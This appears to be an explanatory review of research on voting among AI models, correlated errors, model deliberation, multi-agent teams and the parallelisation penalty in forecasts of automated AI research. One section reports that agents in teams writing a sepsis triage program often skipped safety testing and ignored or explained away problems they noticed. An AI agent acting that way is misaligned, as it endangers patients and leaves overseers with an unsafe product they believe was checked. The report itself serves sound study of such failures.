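Neither eight short attempts nor one long attempt was clearly better. On MBPP+, the short attempts were about as accurate and took less than half the time. On HumanEval+, the long attempt was slightly more accurate and also faster. On LiveCodeBench, the short attempts were slightly more accurate and took about as long.

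On LiveCodeBench, making eight attempts added 9.2 points, reasoning for longer added 7.9, and doing both added 18.4, slightly more than the sum of the separate gains. So longer reasoning and extra attempts seem to fix mostly different failures, at least for this model.

Fifty short attempts scored 52.6% on LiveCodeBench, no better than eight, although at least one of the fifty was right on about 65% of the tasks. Fifty long attempts scored 64.6%, and at least one was right on 68% of the tasks, so the tests missed far fewer of the right programs. The two versions also had different training, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the length of the reasoning.

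### Voting when models share mistakes

Many questions have no test that can check the answer, so people have to rely on a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions without letting them search the internet. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

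The majority vote was almost ten points more accurate than the average model, which was right on 74.6% of the questions, but less accurate than Gemini. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting doesn't help therefore depends on the comparison. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority of 15 models of average accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time. The vote lost to Gemini because weaker models could outvote it. The panel included several old models, and two scored below 60%. A smaller panel of the strongest models might have done better, just as small groups of accurate economists did at least as well as larger crowds.

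Coverage, the share of questions that at least one model answers correctly, is a poor measure of what models know on a multiple-choice test, because guessing alone can make it high. Fifteen people guessing at random would include at least one right answer on 98.7% of four-option questions. The models' coverage was 98.4%, which Manrique and colleagues take to mean that the models collectively know the answers. Coverage is informative when a right answer is hard to hit by luck, as with a working program or a proof.

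The models shared some mistakes because a few of the hardest questions referred to a document they hadn't seen or to a court ruling issued after their training. Changing the panel wouldn't have supplied the missing facts unless one of its members could look them up.

### How many judges three models are worth

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested majority voting on questions with two possible answers. The questions came from prediction markets, where people bet on events and someone must later decide whether each event happened. Three models, one each from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, judged 1,189 questions using the same search results. Individually, they were right 81.2% to 82.4% of the time. Their majority vote was right 82.9% of the time, compared with about 91% for three equally accurate judges whose errors were independent.

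The correlations between the models' errors were 0.53, 0.58 and 0.69, averaging 0.60. The effective number of judges was therefore 3/(1 + 2 × 0.60), or about 1.4. The formula is meant for averages of estimates, so it is only a rough guide to votes, but the result fits the small gain.

Giving all the models the same evidence must have caused some of this correlation. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* that season. He did, but none of the ten articles the search found mentioned him, and all three models answered no. Separate searches might have made the errors less alike.

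The vote was more useful for showing which answers needed checking. When all three models agreed, they were right 88.3% of the time, but when they split two to one, the majority was right only 57.8% of the time. On the 563 questions where they agreed and reported high confidence, they were right 97.9% of the time. Accepting those answers and having a person check the rest would save almost half the work.

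Better models may share even more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that two models often gave the same answer when both were wrong. This was more common if they had the same developer or basic design, or were similar in size. It was also more common if both were accurate, possibly because accurate models mostly fail on questions that are misleading or have a wrong answer key. If the pattern continues, a vote among future models will remove a smaller share of their errors than the same vote among weaker ones. The models in that comparison are now old, so we can't be sure the pattern will hold for newer ones.

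### Thirty copies of one model

Copies of a single model share even more errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured this in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* using Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. They collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open models, averaged the answers of teams of up to 30 copies, and measured errors in powers of ten.

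For the typical model, 91% of the variation in its errors came from the average mistake it made on each question, which all its copies shared. The other 9% was noise. A team of 30 copies was therefore equivalent to 1.1 independent judges and had only 1.7% less error than a single copy. If the copies had shared no error on any question, averaging 30 of them would have cut the error by at least 74%.

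Every model tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but this explained only about a sixth of their shared error. Most of the rest was specific to the question. An estimated 5% of the questions might have wrong answer keys, but removing those questions changed little.

Making the copies more random didn't help much either. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model pick less likely words more often, made the answers in a team much more varied but changed the team's error by only about 1%, because the extra variation was noise that averaging removed. Giving copies different roles may not produce independent reasoning. Patel (2026), in *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees*, told three copies of a small model to act as a methodical solver, a sceptical verifier and a concise expert, and their written reasoning was still nearly the same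 by a measure of text similarity. Similar texts can reach different answers, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of errors.

Mixing different models helped more. A team of five different models of about equal accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of each one. But Fortuna and Bertalanič tried 4,928 mixtures, and none did significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. The models were all fairly small (3 to 72 billion parameters), and the researchers turned off their extended reasoning. Stronger models that reason for longer might have less shared error or a different mix of errors.

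### Forecasts by a crowd of models

When models forecast events, their errors can look even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Taken at face value, this means that any number of such models would be equivalent to at most about 1.3 independent judges.

However, forecast errors are correlated even when nobody has made a mistake. If two forecasters rightly say that an event is 70% likely, both are off by 30 points when it happens and by 70 when it doesn't. Nobody could have removed that shared error, so the correlations don't measure how much the models misunderstood in common. Some of the models may also have seen the outcomes during training.

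In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) took more care to avoid that problem. He asked 15 models for probabilities on prediction-market questions and scored the combined forecasts on the 94 questions that were settled after all the models' training had ended. This restriction matters because Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, was right on 70% of the questions settled before its training ended but 44% of the later ones.

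On the 94 questions, the plain average of the models' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. A weighted combination of the forecasts, with weights fitted to 160 earlier questions, scored 0.241. The weights tended to be higher for models whose errors were less correlated with the others', rather than for the most accurate models. Nine of the 15 models had negative weights, so the combined forecast went down when they gave an event a higher probability.

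Douven sees this as evidence that the crowd is valuable because its members make different errors. That may be right, but 0.241 is only slightly better than 0.25, and the learned formula beat the plain average on just 46 of the 94 questions. Some of the improvement probably came from making the forecasts less extreme. A simpler formula, which used only two of the models and can't produce a forecast below 27% or above 73%, scored 0.243. Human traders did far better than the models, even when Douven used only market prices from before the models' training ended. The models had no search tools and little room to reason, so current systems that can search and reason at length would probably do better.

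### Models that talk to each other

In the Buenos Aires debates, small groups of people who talked before answering produced better estimates than a large crowd. Joaquín Navajas, one of the researchers behind those debates, has since tried a similar procedure on AI models. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) used three small, cheap models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Each model first answered alone and gave a reason. One copy of each then joined a chat, where the three exchanged messages of about seven words for up to ten rounds and tried to agree. In most of the experiments, each model then read the conversation and answered alone again.

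In one experiment, the models looked at 14 photographs of a jar and estimated how many plastic discs it held. A typical single answer was off by a factor of about 3.0. Averaging the three first answers reduced this to 2.8, and the answer the models agreed on after talking was off by a factor of 2.5. Models that saw only the others' numbers improved less, so the reasons exchanged in conversation seem to have helped as well as the numbers.

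The models also rated 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The organisers had rejected half of them and picked the other half for talks. The groups' ratings after discussion matched those decisions slightly better than the average of their first ratings did. Discussion also made the models better at detecting when an AI agent was misbehaving.

Finally, the models forecast 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup before the matches took place. Groups that talked did better than the average of the separate forecasts on 31 of the 44. They were also statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from a betting market, although the market had the latest news and the models had only the team names. But the market's favourite won 35 times out of 44, so a forecaster could do quite well by backing the stronger team. The market may also have a modest advantage that 44 results are too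 few to detect.

### Copies gain nothing from talking

For the jars and for some of the papers, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also formed groups from three copies of the same model. For all three models and on both tasks, these groups were no more accurate after talking than the average of their members' first answers, while the mixed groups improved. Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so they can rarely correct each other. Pooled medical diagnoses were also most accurate when the groups included both doctors and models.

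A mixed group still may not be the best choice. On the jars, the papers and the World Cup, the average of one model's separate answers beat the mixed group's answer. The best model was Gemini on the jars and the World Cup, but Claude on the papers, where Gemini did worse than the mixed group. Someone who knows which model is best at a task is probably better off using it, but otherwise a mixed group avoids relying on a poor one. All three models were small, and we don't know whether the strongest models would gain as much from talking.

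The Fermi experiment gave a similar result for copies. Fortuna and Bertalanič let teams of copies see each other's answers and revise their own in two more rounds. Disagreement within teams of five fell by 93%, but the error that the copies shared stayed the same. The teams' answers improved slightly, but copies that revised without seeing other answers improved at least as much, so the gain seems to have come from trying again. A software fault showed some teams wrong numbers, but leaving those teams out didn't change the result.

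Kota reports that discussion substantially reduced accuracy. When the three models on the prediction-market questions read each other's reasoning and could change their answers, the group was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a simple vote. Kota attributes this to confidently wrong models talking others out of right answers.

The figures don't support this explanation. Only 88 individual answers changed after the models read each other's reasoning. Of these, 45 went from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two answers out of more than 3,500. That loss is far too small to lower the group's accuracy by almost seven points. The models must already have been about six points less accurate before they saw each other's answers, perhaps because their instructions were different in this version. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether discussion does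 harm.

It does suggest that agreement is a weaker sign of a correct answer once models have talked. When all three models agreed from the start in this version, they were right 80% of the time. When they agreed only after reading each other's reasoning, they were right 57% of the time, barely above the 53% when they never agreed. The 57% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 58 questions. But anyone who wants to use agreement as a sign of reliability should record the models' answers before they talk.

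## Teams of AI agents and the case for faster or more numerous AI researchers

Copies of one model gain little by all answering the same question, but people who expect AI to transform science mostly imagine the copies dividing up the work. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks like a person but much faster. He estimated that a mind running 10,000 times faster than a brain could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence is a huge number of smaller minds that together far outperform any existing organisation. He expected it to do best on problems that workers can divide into parts, solve in parallel and check separately. A quality superintelligence thinks better than people do.

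In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagined millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most fields, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He called them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". According to Fortune (2026), he wrote in January 2026 that such systems might arrive within one to two years.

Amodei doesn't expect all this intelligence to speed up science in proportion. Once intelligence is plentiful, he expects other things to limit progress, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. These limits include the speed of the physical world, a lack of good data, the complexity of systems such as the human body, human constraints such as the rules for clinical trials, and the laws of physics. Even for a very clever biologist, cells can take days to grow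 and trials on people often take years.

He therefore guesses that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. Progress would be ten times faster, though the workforce would have grown by far more than ten times. He is very sceptical that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one, because some experiments can't start until others have finished.

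Many biologists expect less. Amodei replies that the biggest discoveries often come from the same few people, which suggests that skill matters more than waiting for results. Biologists also knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, for about 25 years before anyone turned it into a gene-editing tool. But such opportunities are easier to see afterwards, so the example may exaggerate how many a cleverer scientist would find.

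### Why a million researchers may not be enough

Sceptics can accept that the copies would be brilliant and still doubt that a million would be much more useful than a thousand. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) points out that two copies of the same blueprint are worth no more than one. Extra researchers therefore help only if they can do different things. Trammell, an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds.

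Ideas also get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. And copies of a model have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

He still thinks automated research would probably lead to explosive growth, but he argues that the usual forecasts leave out something that could delay, slow or, in the worst case, prevent it.

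### The parallelisation penalty

Economists express the cost of duplicated work as an exponent. In a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI, technology grows at a rate proportional to

N^λ/A^β.

Here N is the number of researchers working at once, A is the level of technology so far, and β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If researchers never duplicate each other's work, λ (lambda) is 1, and doubling their number doubles the rate of progress. Duplication lowers λ below 1, and the difference between λ and 1 is the parallelisation penalty.

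| λ | 1,000 researchers count as | 1 million researchers count as | Increase in staff needed to double output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 16 | 251 | 5.7 times |
| 0.5 | 32 | 1,000 | 4 times |
| 0.75 | 178 | 31,600 | 2.5 times |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 million | 2 times |

At λ = 0.4, the thousandth researcher adds about 0.6% as much as the first. At λ = 0.75, it's about 13%.

This penalty is milder than the one on averaging. A panel of judges whose errors correlate at 0.3 is never worth more than 3.3 independent judges, while N^λ grows without limit. Trammell thinks this unlimited growth overstates the benefit of adding researchers. With any given set of tools, only so many researchers can do useful work at once, so beyond some number, extra ones would add nothing until the tools improved.

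One researcher working 1,000 times faster avoids the penalty, because there is no one else's work to duplicate. But the experiments still take just as long. Suppose a 100-day project consists of 90 days of thinking and 10 days of waiting for results. A researcher who thinks 1,000 times faster finishes the thinking in about two hours and the project in just over ten days, which is about ten times faster overall. Thinking a million times faster would save only about two more hours.

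### How much forecasts depend on λ

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will far surpass the best people at nearly all mental work. The model's default value for the exponent λ is about 0.5 for coding, so 10,000 times as many coders provide 100 times as much effective labor. The model then combines this labor with the computing power available for experiments, and plenty of one can only partly make up for a shortage of the other.

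We can use the model's formula to see how much λ matters. Suppose the number of coders grows 10,000-fold while computing power stays the same, and suppose, for illustration, that coding and computing power have equal weight:

| λ | Growth in effective coding work | Growth in experiments completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40 times | 4.9 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 6.7 times |
| 0.75 | 1,000 times | 13 times |

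Raising λ from 0.4 to 0.75 multiplies effective coding work by 25 but experiments by less than three, because computing power becomes the bottleneck. So forecasters who account for experiments have less reason to argue about λ.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also assumes diminishing returns to labour. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, treats the tasks that AI can't yet do as the bottleneck, since people work more slowly than AI. Automating 99% of tasks would let people concentrate on the remaining 1%, as if there were 100 times as many researchers. If the speed of research is proportional to labour raised to the power of 0.5, that would make research ten times as fast. With a power of 0.4, it would be about six times as fast.

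Other forecasts are about whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. That depends partly on λ divided by β. Cunningham and colleagues estimate this ratio from past growth, without needing to know λ itself. They calculate that, for progress to keep accelerating, each extra point on an index of AI capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents arrived, though the figure seems to be rising.

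However, the ratio alone doesn't determine the effect of a sudden jump in the number of researchers. It is 1 whether λ and β are both 0.4 or both 0.75, but a thousandfold increase in researchers would initially speed up progress 16 times in the first case and 178 times in the second.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that only gains in efficiency increase the supply of automated researchers, by letting the same chips run more of them. It finds that greater capability instead raises the limit on what automated research can achieve.

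A reader commenting on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* objected that formal models can make guesses look like evidence. This is a fair worry about λ, because human research workforces have grown gradually, and their history provides little evidence about what would happen if the number of researchers rose a thousandfold in a year.

### One agent or a team on the same budget

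Experiments with AI agents can test the value of numbers more directly. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team, using 260 combinations of model, team design and type of task. They gave each side about the same amount of computation, so a single agent could reason for more rounds while a team had to split its allowance among its members. The table compares the average success of the best and worst kinds of team with that of a single agent:

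| Type of task | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Computer tasks by typed command | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Unlike the Minecraft tasks, financial questions are easy to divide, because different agents can search the news and company filings at the same time. To build a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although the recipe took one step to find and every agent could already see the inventory.

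Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If that pattern holds for newer models, which succeed more often, teams will help on fewer tasks. But the statistical model behind the threshold explains only 37% of the variation in results, and all the AI models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17-fold in teams whose members worked independently and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator, but these figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures created. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. The independent teams were also at a disadvantage because they had no step for comparing their members' answers.

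*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested such findings on agents that work with a user and concluded that the burden of proof is on anyone who proposes a team. But large teams have had some major successes. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) mentions that OpenAI used many agents to obtain its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Several copies of a model also worked together on the attack on HAWK. We don't know whether one agent with the same total computation would have achieved either result.

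### Bigger teams with fewer active members

Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that each serve a different person but share a limited resource. In one of their four settings, four to 16 researchers each ask an agent to run jobs on a shared computing budget too small for all of them. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result. A single Opus 5 agent acting for everyone achieved 64%, and teams that couldn't communicate achieved 7%.

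Many agents never did anything. In teams of four Claude Sonnet 5 agents, 66% acted at some point, compared with 10% in teams of 16, so the average number of active agents fell from about 2.6 to 1.6. With GPT-5.6-sol, the average rose only from 3.3 to 4. Teams of different sizes had different sets of jobs, which may partly explain these results.

When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead who had to put the most valuable jobs first, Claude teams serving four or eight people did better than the single agent, but teams serving 16 still did not.

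In a simulated clinic, teams of Opus 5 agents had to find appointments for urgent patients. They succeeded 81% of the time when they could share only patient notes and a calendar, and 69.5% of the time when they could also send messages. When a messaging team missed the deadline for a patient whose details had arrived over several calls, at least one agent knew all the urgent facts by the end in 80% of cases, so lack of information often wasn't the problem.

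Firmer instructions about booking raised the messaging teams' success from 70.5% to 95.3%. The single agent had scored 84.3%, but apparently without those instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that a team is better.

These agents were serving people with competing requests, but agents can also waste effort simply because they think alike, as *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows. Nine agents chose between a service that could complete six jobs and one that could complete two. If all nine choose the larger service, they complete six jobs and leave the smaller one idle. If each chooses at random, with about a 72% chance of picking the larger one, they complete 7.4 jobs on average.

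Groups wasted less capacity when each agent saw a different random number than when all nine saw the same one. In two of the models, this happened even though the agents picked each service about equally often in both versions. This kind of duplicated work lowers λ, and here a trivial change reduced it.

### When nobody checks the whole

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked single agents and teams of nine to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because catching 95% of cases would cost about $1,445 per patient even if the program treated nobody without sepsis.

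When the agents were copies of Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less for two less capable models. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, so a more capable model doesn't reliably make a better or worse team.

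Catching fewer cases also saved money, so part of the gap reflects a different choice between two incompatible goals. But the transcripts show that agents in teams were less likely to test whether the finished program was safe. When they noticed a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as somebody else's job.

This resembles the reduced effort of people in groups, though the cause may differ. Each agent had instructions to write one part of the program, and developers usually want agents to stay within their task. Having agents review each other's work or talk in a group chat didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to appoint one agent as safety lead, with permission to change anyone's code, and have the project manager write down the safety requirements. Without the written requirements, appointing a safety lead worked well for three of the five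 models.

### Choosing better experiments

Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments to run, but a researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while another agent wrote the code and ran it on a single chip. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per problem, worked under the same limits, and the best human attempt at each problem was the standard for comparison.

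Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as that standard, though the data are compatible with any figure from 1.15 to 4.4. In the 100-day project above, a 2.3-fold improvement would cut the ten days of waiting to a little over four. Each attempt by the model cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an attempt by an expert.

This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the models' final results has doubled about every 15 months throughout. Recent models seem to have improved mainly at reaching a good result quickly.

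None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. The experts were, however, better at dealing with noise. The strongest of them measured how much results varied between repeated runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that variation, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

The problems also suited AI in some ways. Each came with a clear score, and hiding it on four of them roughly halved the models' efficiency, though four problems are too few to establish the size of the effect. The researchers could run only one experiment at a time, so the test doesn't show how well a model would direct thousands of chips. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a longer run gives more rounds in which to learn from results, while more chips only allow more experiments per round.

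Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Model. The chance that better choice of research would be enough by itself to keep AI progress accelerating rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the recent trend continues and that skills they didn't measure, such as choosing which problems to work on, improve just as fast.

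### What carries over from human groups

Some of what slows down human groups shouldn't apply to AI. Copies of a model don't tire, and they can all write at once instead of taking turns to speak. A new copy starts with the same training as the others and can read their notes, code and results without years of education. Estimates of λ from human research may therefore be too low for AI.

They may also be too high, because a thousand copies of a model are more likely to make the same mistakes than a thousand human researchers, who have had different teachers and careers. Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to train AI teams to be more varied than human teams, though today's AI teams are much less varied.

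Teams of people and teams of AI agents both face the difficulty of dividing a task, and both need someone to take responsibility for the whole. But it's much easier to reorganise a team of agents, or to rerun a project with a different number of them. Trammell proposes measuring the penalty directly by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and seeing how much progress each group makes in a fixed time.
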